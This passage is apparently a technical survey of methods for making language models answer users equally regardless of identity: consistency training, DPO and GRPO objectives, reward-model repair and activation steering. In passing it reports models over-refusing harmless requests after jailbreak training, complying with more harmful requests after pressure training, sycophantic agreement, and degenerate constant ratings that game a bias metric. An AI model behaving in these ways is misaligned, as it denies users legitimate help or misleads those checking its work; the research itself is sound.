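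Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the same prompt with the cue, and y an answer that the original model p₀ wrote for x. The loss is −log p(y | x′), as in ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over many such answers, it equals

KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′)) + a constant.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model's answers with the cue towards the answers it originally gave without the cue, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

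For Alexei, x would be the ovulation question alone, and x′ would be his biography followed by the question. Using the version with no biography as the target also avoids making one group of users the standard for the others.

The cue in Chua and colleagues' study was the user's suggestion of an answer to a multiple-choice question, not the user's identity. They chose the suggested answer at random, so that it was sometimes right and the model could not succeed just by avoiding it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, half of them with step-by-step reasoning, and added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general usefulness. They also trained a control model on its own answers to prompts without cues.

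On new question sets, the original model chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it. Consistency training cut this to 3 points, compared with 16 for the control. Across eight biases the training had not covered, such as being swayed by irrelevant facts or mislabelled examples, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control.

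Training on many slightly different wordings of the suggestion reduced the other biases by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording. A developer who wants a model to ignore identity should therefore probably not train on one stock sentence such as "I am a high school student".

### Matching answers or activations

Irpan and Turner's team tested whether it works better to match what the model computes than what it writes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared Chua and colleagues' method with *activation consistency training*, whose loss is the average of

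‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over layers and tokens. Here h(x′) is the activations of the model in training when it processes the prompt with the cue, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations for the clean prompt. Training was unstable when the researchers matched activations at every token, so they compared only the tokens in the two prompts' shared ending. In Alexei's case, that would be the question after the biography. Training would push the model to process the question as if no biography had come before it.

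The cue was again a user suggesting an answer, but this time the suggested answer was always wrong. The table shows how often each model avoided choosing that answer. The last column shows results for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model to prefer the answer to the clean prompt over the answer to the prompt with the cue.

| Model | Before training | Matching answers | Matching activations | DPO |
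|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both kinds of matching improved the four Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini, the strongest model, had less room to improve. It gained 3 points from matching answers and less than one from matching activations, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 87.8%. Matching answers is also easier because it doesn't require access to activations.

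Consistency training can teach a model more than the developer intended. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests even when a user disguised them, for example as role-play. The training pairs contained only requests that the model should refuse. When the researchers matched answers, Gemini's rate of complying with disguised harmful requests fell from 68% to 3% on one test. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that merely look suspicious, down from 98% to 73%. Training pairs for identity could have a similar side effect. If every target answer is a short textbook fact, the model may start giving everyone shorter answers.

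As the smaller Gemma 3 learned to give matching answers to the two prompts, ignoring users' suggestions, its activations for those prompts moved further apart. A model trained this way on user identity might answer Alexei well but still encode an estimate of his schooling.

### Irrelevant facts about a teacher

Of the training experiments described here, the one in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) is closest to Alexei's case. Nam and Demszky asked seven models to rate mathematics lessons from American classroom transcripts, on the same scales experts had already used to score them. Before each transcript they placed a fact that should not affect the rating, such as "This teacher has taught mathematics for over 10 years" or a statement that the teacher had no experience. Such facts may predict how good a teacher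 is in general, but the rating is supposed to reflect only what happened in the transcript.

Most of the facts described the teacher rather than the user. The largest effect of this kind was in Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which rated the same lessons 1.48 points higher on a 7-point scale when the teacher had taken many university courses in mathematics and teaching than when they had taken none.

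One test did vary the user, who claimed to be either the teacher in the transcript or a coach who helps teachers improve. GPT-5 rated classroom management 0.36 points higher when the user claimed to be the teacher, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rating did not change significantly. The two requests also differed in wording, so the user's role may not explain the whole effect. Telling GPT-5 to consider only relevant information did not reduce the gap, which was 0.38 points with that instruction.

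#### Training towards the neutral rating

Nam and Demszky's remedy, *Debiasing-DPO*, begins with the model's own work. The model explains and rates a lesson once without the added fact (y⁺) and once with it (y⁻). DPO then trains the model to prefer y⁺ even when the fact is in the prompt, x′. The loss is

−log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺ | x′) / p₀(y⁺ | x′)) − log(p(y⁻ | x′) / p₀(y⁻ | x′))]),

where β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model p₀.

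This formula depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If training made y⁺ ten times less likely and y⁻ a thousand times less likely, the term in square brackets would rise from 0 to log 100 ≈ 4.6 and the loss would fall, even though the model would rarely give either answer. It could instead give every lesson the same score. To prevent this, Nam and Demszky added a second loss that rewards the model for matching the expert's score when the irrelevant fact is absent.

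They trained four small open models on facts about teaching experience. The table gives results for one scale, which rates how well the teacher supports discussion. Each cell shows the effect of stated experience on the rating, then the rank correlation between the model's ratings and expert scores. A correlation of 1 means the model ranked the lessons in the same order as the experts, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

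| Training | Qwen2.5 (3B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.08 |
| Expert scores only | 0.32 / 0.09 | 0.74 / 0.11 | 0.46 / 0.18 | 1.20 / 0.29 |
| DPO on the model's own ratings | 0.00 / −0.08 | 0.07 / −0.01 | 0.00 / constant | 0.00 / constant |
| Debiasing-DPO | 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.23 | 0.04 / 0.21 |

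DPO without expert scores almost eliminated the gap between experienced and inexperienced teachers, but its ratings were useless. The two larger models gave every lesson the same score, and the two smaller ones gave scores almost unrelated to the experts'. An audit that measured only the gap would have ranked this method best. Training on expert scores alone had the opposite weakness, leaving the bias in place in three models and making it five times larger in Llama 3.1.

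Debiasing-DPO reduced the effect of experience by 84% on average. Nam and Demszky also report that accuracy, measured by correlation, improved by an average of 52%. Most of that improvement comes from Llama 3.1, whose correlation started at 0.08. The other three models improved by 10 to 23%, and a correlation of 0.23 is still weak. In the larger Qwen model, the typical error in the ratings grew from 1.51 to 1.80 points.

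#### What carried over to other facts

The trained models also became less sensitive to related facts about teachers, such as their university courses. Nam and Demszky say the method was less effective for demographic details, though the gap they measured between a white woman and a black man shrank in three of the four models.

Models trained to disregard a fact about the person under discussion did not reliably learn to disregard who was asking. The gap between ratings for a user who claimed to be the teacher and one who claimed to be a coach grew in three of the four models. In Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.06 to 0.62 points. It shrank only in Qwen's larger model, from 0.66 to 0.31.

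The training pairs are also hard to check, because the paper's appendix prints the same 20 sentences under both "positive" and "negative" experience, presumably by mistake.

### From one persona to forty-four

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They studied how a series of harmless biographical facts about a famous person leads a model to answer as that person. After 32 facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time and of benign ones 97% of the time.

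The researchers trained the model on 200 pairs in which the facts were always about Hitler. The target was the model's own answer to the same question without the facts. When trained to match these answers, the model never adopted any of the 44 personas they tested, 43 of which were not in the training pairs. Training on facts about Gandhi instead worked equally well. The researchers conclude that the model learned not to adopt any persona from biographical context.

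This suggests that a developer might not need a training pair for every kind of user. But the test used only four questions, including "What is your name?", and all four were among the 19 in the training pool. The model could have passed by learning its usual answers to those four questions and repeating them regardless of the text before the question. A test with new questions would show whether it had learned the broader rule.

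The experiment also concerns the character a model adopts, not the person it is answering. It is relevant to one part of Alexei's problem, because Claude sometimes replied as though it were the villager in the biography. It gives no evidence about a model that remains an assistant but writes a worse answer because the user seems uneducated.

Gautam and colleagues found that other kinds of transfer can be harmful. They trained a Gemma model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. It did, but it also complied with 87% of harmful requests, up from 49% before the training. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse. A model trained to treat all users alike could similarly stop responding to differences between users that matter.

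### When matching the answers helps

The method depends on four conditions, and user identity can violate each of them.

**Consistency training needs a version of the prompt without the cue.** Deleting Alexei's biography would leave his broken English in place. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a harder case, in which a student's writing style may reveal their background to the model grading their work. When the work is an essay, removing the style would change what the model has to grade. Chua and colleagues met a similar limit when they tested whether the order of two texts affected which one a model preferred. Every prompt has to put one text first, so there was no biasing sentence for the model to learn to ignore. Consistency training barely helped, and the model changed its choice 49% of the time, compared with 51% before.

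For dialect, the developer could pair a dialect version of each question with a standard English version. Someone would then have to check that both versions ask the same thing and decide which one's answer to use as the training target.

The model must already answer well when the prompt says nothing about the user, or training will spread its mistakes to everyone. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 did worse on TruthfulQA with no biography (44%) than with any of the paired biographies. Training it to reproduce its answers without a biography would pull all four groups of users down towards that level, closing the gap by making the better answers worse.

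Irpan and colleagues dealt with this in their work on harmful requests by keeping only clean prompts that the model already refused. A developer could likewise keep only questions that the model answers correctly without a biography. Checking the answers requires an answer key or a reliable judge, so the method loses some of the advantage of not needing correct answers.

The swap should change only the user's identity. Suppose a user writes, "I'm from Kenya. Which vaccinations do I need before I visit home?" Replacing Kenya with Norway also changes the destination, so the original answer would recommend vaccinations for the wrong country. Other links can be harder to notice. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) points out that a text contains many features correlated with the trait a researcher wants to remove. If only "man" is changed to "woman" in a biography,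 the text may still describe a job or hobby that suggests a man, and a model trained on such pairs might keep responding to those details.

Training on swapped identities assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. If a woman and a man each ask which cancer screenings they are due for, a shared answer would be wrong for at least one of them. The developer has to leave such pairs out, and *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* allows for this by restricting which swaps the training uses. But this may not be enough if the model learns a general rule to ignore biography. A 47-year-old who asks about ovulation could then get the textbook answer with no mention of menopause, even though the model was never specifically trained to disregard age. Adding requests whose correct answers differ by identity would help train the model to keep using identity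 where it matters. Separate tests on such requests would show whether it still did.

Even when the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking, training the model to match its answers word for word discourages it from explaining the same facts more simply to a reader who needs that. To allow different wording, a developer could instead require the two answers to receive equal rewards.

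## Making reward equal across swapped identities

Two equally good answers can have hardly a sentence in common. Training a model to give Alexei and the neuroscientist the same words penalizes every harmless difference in phrasing, and the penalty doesn't reflect how much each difference matters. If Alexei's answer drops "though the day varies", it loses a fact but nearly all its other words still match, while a paraphrase that keeps every fact may match hardly any.

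The two answers to an invariant pair may also need different names and pronouns, and Demir and colleagues allow for this. Equal reward looks like a better target than identical wording, because a reward model can give the same score to two differently worded answers.

### Scores under different prompts

Suppose a reward model gives 8 points to the answer written for the neuroscientist and 5 to the one written for Alexei. This doesn't show that Alexei's answer is worse, because scores aren't comparable across prompts. The three-point difference could come entirely from an arbitrary constant added to every score under one of the prompts.

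Researchers can set the constant, but that doesn't make scores comparable between users. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty, η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards an average of zero. If both candidate answers for Alexei were poor and both for the neuroscientist were good, each pair's scores would still average about zero. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) scores answers relative to a reference answer to the same prompt, which would help only if the two users' reference answers were equally good.

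### Four objectives

Demir and colleagues tested four ways to make reinforcement learning account for counterfactual pairs. All four keep the reward model fixed and build on GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Below, x and x′ are the two prompts in a pair, and y and y′ are the model's answers to them.

Three of the objectives use only rewards, and two of those need a way to move an answer from one arm to the other. The researchers wrote a program, τ, that does this by swapping words such as "she" and "he" or "black" and "white". It doesn't change names, quotations or phrases like "Black Friday", and running it twice restores the original text. An answer about ovulation seldom mentions the user's schooling, so τ would usually leave the answers to Alexei and the neuroscientist unchanged.

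#### Matching the next token

*Response Matching* adds a penalty to ordinary GRPO for differences between the model's next-token probabilities, P and Q, under the two prompts. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where M is the average of P and Q. Neither arm serves as the standard for the other, unlike in consistency training, where the model's answer without the cue is the target.

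Averaging the divergence over an answer can hide the few tokens that change what the answer is about. The divergence for one token is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the two arms agree perfectly on 199 tokens and disagree completely on one, the average is only 0.0035, even if that one token is where the model starts a sentence with "As a black person".

#### Averaging over both prompts

*Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts and trains on the average:

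½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

The unknown constants don't matter, because they raise every average in a group by the same amount. The method also removes the bonus that answers get under the prompt they were written for. The two invented answers from earlier, W and B, are equally good but typical of what the model writes for white and black users respectively. W scores 10.33 under the white prompt and 10.00 under the black one, while B scores 10.24 and 10.09. Both average 10.165, so training no longer favours either.

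But an average doesn't reflect the gap between the two scores. In Demir and colleagues' example, an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one with rewards of 5 and 5. Its rewritten version gets the same 6 in the other arm, so training encourages the model to give both users an answer that suits only one of them.

The average, like any reward that both users share, can also enlarge an existing difference. If a model comments on gender in 10% of answers to women and 2% of answers to men, and training multiplies the odds of such comments by ten for both groups, the rates become 53% and 17%.

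#### Matching average rewards

*Reward Expectation Matching* penalises the gap between the average rewards in the two arms, μ and μ′, through the loss ½(μ − μ′)². In practice, this changes the training reward of each answer in the first arm to

Aᵢ − α(μ − μ′)(rᵢ − μ),

where Aᵢ is the usual GRPO advantage and α sets the strength of the correction. When the first arm has the higher average, its best answers lose credit. The correction in the other arm has the opposite sign, so its best answers gain credit. To keep an answer from influencing the average that judges it, the researchers estimate its own arm's average from the rest of the group.

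This objective compares scores across prompts, so the unknown constants do not cancel. Some of the score gap it corrects may come from these arbitrary constants rather than from a difference in the answers.

#### Matching rewards after rewriting

*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* avoids that problem by scoring both arms' answers under one prompt at a time. It measures two gaps:

δ = average of r(x, y) − average of r(x, τ(y′))

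δ′ = average of r(x′, y′) − average of r(x′, τ(y))

and trains the model to reduce ½δ² + ½δ′². The answers W and B show why this matters. The table gives the gap that each objective would measure.

| What the model writes | Gap in average reward | Gaps after rewriting (white prompt, black prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| W for white users, B for black users | 0.24 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| W for everyone | 0.33 | 0, 0 |
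| B for everyone | 0.15 | 0, 0 |

Plain reward matching penalises a model more for giving everyone answer W than for tailoring its answer to the user's race. The version with rewriting produces a gap only when the model tailors its answer.

In the first arm, the training reward becomes

Aᵢ − α · δ · (rᵢ − average r) + α · δ′ · (rᵢ^τ − average r^τ),

where rᵢ^τ is the score of the rewritten answer under the other prompt. Suppose both gaps are 1 point and α is 0.1, the value the researchers chose. An answer that scores 2 points above average under its own prompt but 1 point below average under the other gets a correction of 0.1 × (−2 − 1) = −0.3. An answer that is 2 points above average under both gets 0.1 × (−2 + 2) = 0, so it keeps all its credit.

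The correction shrinks as the gap does, so at a gap of 0.1 points the tailored answer would lose only 0.03. The extra reward that the reward model gives tailored answers doesn't shrink with it, so this objective can limit the drift but can't hold the gap at exactly zero. Raising α to 0.2 reduced one measure of bias further, but it also lowered the general reward, the accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, and the scores for written answers.

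Even reward gaps of zero would not prove that users get the same information. If the reward model gave the same score to a complete answer and an incomplete one, the language model could give the complete answer to the neuroscientist and the incomplete one to Alexei without penalty.

### The data and the judges

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 counterfactual pairs, 1,636 black/white and 946 female/male. The prompts came from four public sources: HealthBench (health questions), Anthropic's Helpful Base and HelpSteer2 (general requests), and Wikidata (facts about public figures). Kimi K2.5 wrote the two versions of each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checked them and labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic. Another 725 prompts involve no person.

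If the original prompt did not mention race or gender, Kimi added a mention. This produced some odd requests, such as "How do I help white grandma find a Medicare plan?" A user who writes that seems to want a remark about race, so models may make such remarks more often on these prompts than in ordinary use.

Each version started from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model as plain GRPO. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the invariant pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating the quarters so that every pair was used for testing once. Three judges (Meta's Muse Glimmer, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) scored four sampled answers per prompt from 0 to 4 on each criterion. An answer that relied on a stereotype could get at most 1 for consistent substance. The final score is the median of the judges' averages, on a scale from 0 to 100.

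### What improved and what went wrong

All four objectives ended with about the same general reward as plain GRPO on the 725 prompts without people, so greater invariance did little harm by that measure. The written answers from all four also scored higher than plain GRPO's, but the objectives failed in different ways.

| Objective | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Good results on forced-choice tests | Short phrases about identity, and answers that start alike but drift apart |
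| Reward Symmetrization | Fewer stereotypes, smaller differences in tone and substance | Whole paragraphs of unrequested remarks about identity |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Better written answers than plain GRPO | Different substance, and identity-based framing in one arm |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Highest marks for written answers | Mostly unrequested remarks and disclaimers |

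A model answers a forced-choice test with a single token, which is exactly what Response Matching stabilises. The model's written answers could still differ in important ways. In one pair, a white user and a black user each asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model told the white user to claim an employer's matching pension contributions and to pay off high-interest debt. It gave the black user neither piece of advice, and instead named black-led organisations and quoted doubtful-looking statistics about black savers.

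Token similarity was also a poor guide to quality. Two pairs of answers from Response Matching had almost the same next-token divergence, 0.0066 and 0.0069, but the judges gave one pair 64 points and the other 27.

Reward Symmetrization did not equalize the answers to a question about mortgages. A user who said he was a man got a neutral comparison of fixed and variable rates. A user who said she was a woman got an extra section that called fixed rates the safer choice for women because of their lower average incomes and career breaks. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts, so averaging the two scores does not discourage it.

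A method that equalises answers can leave both users equally misinformed. When asked about Disneyland rides for a ten-year-old, the Response Matching model recommended Test Track for both the boy and the girl, but that ride is in Florida and Disneyland is in California.

None of the objectives restored the starting model's invariance. Before training, each group's own answers scored almost the same as the other group's rewritten answers. After training with the best objective, they scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, and plain GRPO left a larger difference for every group. On DiscrimEval, which tests yes-or-no decisions about people, the model trained with Reward Expectation Matching also had a far larger gap than the starting model.

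### Keeping identity where it matters

In another experiment, Demir and colleagues mixed invariant pairs with dependent requests and prompts without people. They applied either Reward Symmetrization or the rewriting objective to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else. The judges scored answers to dependent requests on whether they used identity sensibly, in a suitable tone, and in a way that made the answer more useful.

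With plain GRPO, these marks fell during training because the model used identity less judiciously and its tone became less appropriate. With either remedy, the marks stayed close to the starting model's. All the trained versions used identity to improve their answers more than the starting model did. This is good evidence that a model can learn to ignore race and gender in some requests and still be able to use them in others.

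The multiple-choice results are less encouraging. On questions where the right answer treats two groups differently, plain GRPO and Reward Symmetrization became more accurate, but accuracy stayed lower with the rewriting objective. That objective may have made the model somewhat less likely to distinguish between groups in general. On DiscrimEval, both remedies ended with as large a gap as plain GRPO.

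### Who decides which requests are invariant?

All of these objectives depend on the labels to separate useful tailoring from prejudice. Suppose someone marks the 47-year-old's question about ovulation as invariant. An answer that mentions menopause would score higher under her prompt than under a 25-year-old's, and the rewriting objective would penalise it for that difference.

GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the pairs in this dataset using a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. Under the policy, positively framed requests are invariant by default, and labeling a pair dependent requires identifying the specific content that should differ. Among the health questions, 77% of pairs are invariant and 8% are dependent.

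Classifying borderline requests takes a lot of judgment. The researchers classify requests for gift recommendations as agnostic, but requests for rides that a boy or girl would enjoy as invariant. They plan to release the pairs but not their evaluation rubrics or data splits, to avoid presenting their view as ground truth.

The labels also apply to whole requests, even when only part of the answer should depend on the user. Alexei may need the same facts as the neuroscientist but in simpler words, so the facts are invariant and the wording is dependent. A developer could handle this by matching only the reward for factual completeness across identities, not the reward for style. Users could help settle the remaining cases. A black user might welcome the names of black-led savings organisations or find them patronising, and neither a reward model nor a panel of judges is well placed to predict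 which.

### Repairing the reward model

All four objectives work around a reward model whose scores change with the user's identity. The alternative is to change the reward model itself, so that ordinary reinforcement learning has less bias to exploit.

#### Making scores independent of identity

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a definition by Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. A reward model is invariant to an irrelevant factor Z if changing only Z would leave the score as it was. Testing this directly requires two versions of each example, which are often hard to write. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a weaker condition, that scores be statistically independent of Z. They sort the examples into groups by Z and add a penalty to the usual loss:

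−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ · (sum of MMD over all pairs of groups).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, here the scores of two groups. Researchers have also tried a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with preferred answers and rejected ones only with rejected ones.

Wang and colleagues point out that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Suppose a reward model gives the neuroscientist's complete answers 2 points and thin answers 1, and does the reverse for Alexei. If half of each user's answers are complete, both users have the same mix of 1s and 2s, and the penalty is zero. The conditional version would detect the reversal if raters had preferred complete answers for both users. But if they had preferred thin answers for Alexei, his preferred answers would score 2, like the neuroscientist's, and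 the conditional penalty would also be zero.

To test the method on discrimination, the researchers took 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that mention demographic terms and sorted them into 60 groups by age, gender and race. These terms included ordinary words such as "old", "white" and "mature", so the groups are rough. The researchers then trained a Llama 3 model with each reward model and tested each trained model on DiscrimEval, which varies the person a decision is about, not the user. Lower numbers in the table mean a trait had less influence on the decision.

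| Reward model | Stated gender | Stated race | Gender from name | Race from name | Age, with name | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Causal, conditional | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Causal, unconditional | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

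The unconditional version halved the average compared with an ordinary reward model, and most of the improvement came from age. Race suggested by a name still had nearly as much influence as before, and the conditional version made gender bias from names worse. The results for stated gender and race are tiny, but they fit Demir and colleagues' finding that ordinary reinforcement learning widens small gaps.

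Their sycophancy test is more closely related to the user, but it measures something narrow. Users suggested an answer that was always correct, and the researchers attached "Yes, you are right" to the preferred reply 80% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled replies for 93% of prompts. The conditional method cut this to 20% of prompts. These figures exclude prompts where 49 of the 50 replies began with the phrase, and agreeing with a correct user is not an error. A newer method, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), separates the features that should determine reward from those that should not, and also reduced sensitivity to answer length and sycophancy.

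#### Predicting every group's preferences equally well

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) instead equalise how confidently the reward model predicts the choices that people in different groups made. Let qᵢ be the average probability the model gives to the answers that group i preferred. Their simplest constraint requires |qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ γ for every pair of groups. If q is 0.75 for one group and 0.65 for another, and γ is 0.02, the gap of 0.10 exceeds the limit by 0.08. Training adds a penalty for such violations and adjusts the penalty's weight along the way.

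Another version compares people only with others who share an "unrestricted" attribute, one that may legitimately affect the answer. Choi and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, although the method never swaps anyone's identity. They give age and education as examples. A developer who treated education as unrestricted would let the reward model treat Alexei differently from the neuroscientist because of his schooling.

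The training data was PRISM, whose participants both wrote the prompts and rated the answers. Predicting different groups' preferences equally well helps if the reward model had predicted some groups' preferences poorly, but it does not make the answers equally accurate. If less educated participants preferred answers that confirmed their beliefs, a model that predicted their choices perfectly would reward those answers even when they were wrong.

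Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that a fairer reward produces an assistant that is at least as fair, apart from a small error. This can't hold for accuracy gaps in general. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time for the neuroscientist and 60% for Alexei, while raters choose the right answer 80% of the time for her and 94% for him. With β = 1, an ordinary reward model that matches these rates would raise accuracy to about 97% for her and 96% for him. A reward model constrained to predict 87% for both would raise it to about 98% and 91%, leaving a wider gap because the constraint removes an imbalance that was helping Alexei catch up.

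The experiments used the reward model only to choose between multiple-choice options or pick the best of ten sampled answers, and did not train an assistant on it. On BBQ, which asks about people described in the question, the measured bias of a small Gemma model fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the constraint, with little change in accuracy. Two other models improved less. The baseline was the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from PRISM itself.

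#### Targeting the interaction

Neither repair directly measures whether the reward model changes its preference between two answers when the user changes. Counterfactual pairs make that possible. For any two answers y₁ and y₂ that suit both prompts, a developer could penalise the square of

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)].

The constants cancel, leaving only the interaction, which for W and B is 0.09 − (−0.09) = 0.18. A reward model trained this way could still score complete answers higher than thin ones, but the margin would have to be the same for Alexei as for the neuroscientist. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then give the language model no incentive to tailor the facts to the user, but it would also do nothing specific to close a gap that the language model already had.

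## Editing the model's internal estimate of the user

A developer can also use *steering*, which changes the model's activations while it writes its answer but leaves the prompt and the model's parameters unchanged. If Alexei's biography makes his answer worse by leading the model to estimate that he has little schooling, changing that estimate should restore the answer's quality, even though the biography is still in the prompt.

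### Three operations on a direction

Steering assumes that a trait corresponds to a *direction* in the activations. A direction u is a list of numbers as long as the activations h, scaled to length 1, and the product h · u measures how far the activations lie along it. Developers can change that value in three ways:

- *Adding the direction* shifts the value by a chosen amount α: h′ = h + αu.
- *Removing the component* sets the value to zero: h′ = h − (h · u)u.
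- *Setting the component to a neutral average* moves the value to b, the midpoint between two groups' averages: h′ = h − (h · u − b)u.

Suppose the value on a schooling direction is 9 for the neuroscientist and 5 for Alexei.

| Edit | Neuroscientist | Alexei |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the midpoint | 7 | 7 |

Adding 4 gives Alexei the value the neuroscientist had, but adding it for everyone leaves the difference between them at 4, so addition suits a developer who knows which users need it. The other two edits give the users the same value along this direction, and the developer doesn't have to know who needs the edit. Removal can be risky because zero may be far from any value the later layers normally receive.

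Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set, as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise. They can also use a probe's weights, though the model may not rely on the same signal when it answers.

### A dashboard for the user estimate

Work on steering a chatbot's estimate of its user began with TalkTuner. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). A panel beside the chat window shows the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status, with a percentage for its confidence. The user can pin any of these to a different value and get a new answer.

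The researchers trained two kinds of probe on their synthetic conversations. *Reading probes* used the activations at the end of an added sentence, "I think the [attribute] of this user is". *Control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. To steer the model, they added a probe's weights to the activations in ten of the middle and later layers.

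The test used 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two opposite settings of the trait, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its setting, a task it would get right half the time by guessing.

| Trait | Reading probes: accuracy | Reading probes: steering success | Control probes: accuracy | Control probes: steering success |
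|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socio-economic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The probes that predicted a trait slightly more accurately were worse at steering it. Garg objects that wording alone predicts these traits about as well as the probes do. That objection also applies to the accuracy figures, but not to the steering results, because the user's words stayed the same during steering.

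The steering test measures whether answers change in a recognisable direction, not whether they get worse. In one example, though, the chatbot was asked about travel to Hawaii and first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but said no direct flights were available after the researchers set the user's socio-economic status to low. Altering the model's estimate of the user can evidently produce a false answer, although a strong artificial change may have effects that an ordinary conversation with a poor user would not.

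Nineteen people then used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the displayed estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A panel that always displayed "adult, female, college" would have scored at least 82%, because all 19 people had a degree, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women. Over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

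Participants learned more from using the controls than from seeing the estimates. Nearly half used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his status to low. Three got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants strongly wanted the controls (6.0 out of 7), though five were uncomfortable seeing themselves classified.

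With a dashboard, users have to correct the problem themselves. Alexei would have to suspect that his schooling was affecting the answer and then tell the system he was a graduate, which might get him an explanation he couldn't follow.

### Correcting the estimate or neutralising it

In their study of stereotyped conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to correct estimates that had drifted from the identity a user had stated. They added the probe weights for the stated group, again in ten layers. They then measured the *surprisal* of each group's name, meaning how improbable it was according to the model, after the words "I think the race of this user is" or the equivalent for another trait.

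After steering, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it did in every conversation. Answers also mentioned the stated group more often. The right steering strength varied between models. The researchers multiplied the probe weights by 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose weights were about a hundred times smaller. When they steered too strongly, the answer degenerated until it consisted only of the group's name.

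They also tried to make the model less certain about users who had not stated their identity, by steering towards the probe's "no information" class. This mostly failed, and answers to questions where identity was relevant named the stereotyped group more often than before. This is probably because the researchers had trained the class on greetings that mention no trait, so adding its weights pushes the activations towards those greetings without removing the effect of six rounds of stereotyped conversation.

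Correcting the model's estimate of a user is a different goal from keeping that estimate from affecting the facts in its answers. Correction helps a woman whom the model has mistaken for a man, but it doesn't help Alexei. The model is right that he has little schooling, and an accurate estimate can still lead it to give a wrong answer about ovulation. He needs the facts in his answer to be the same whatever the model estimates about him.

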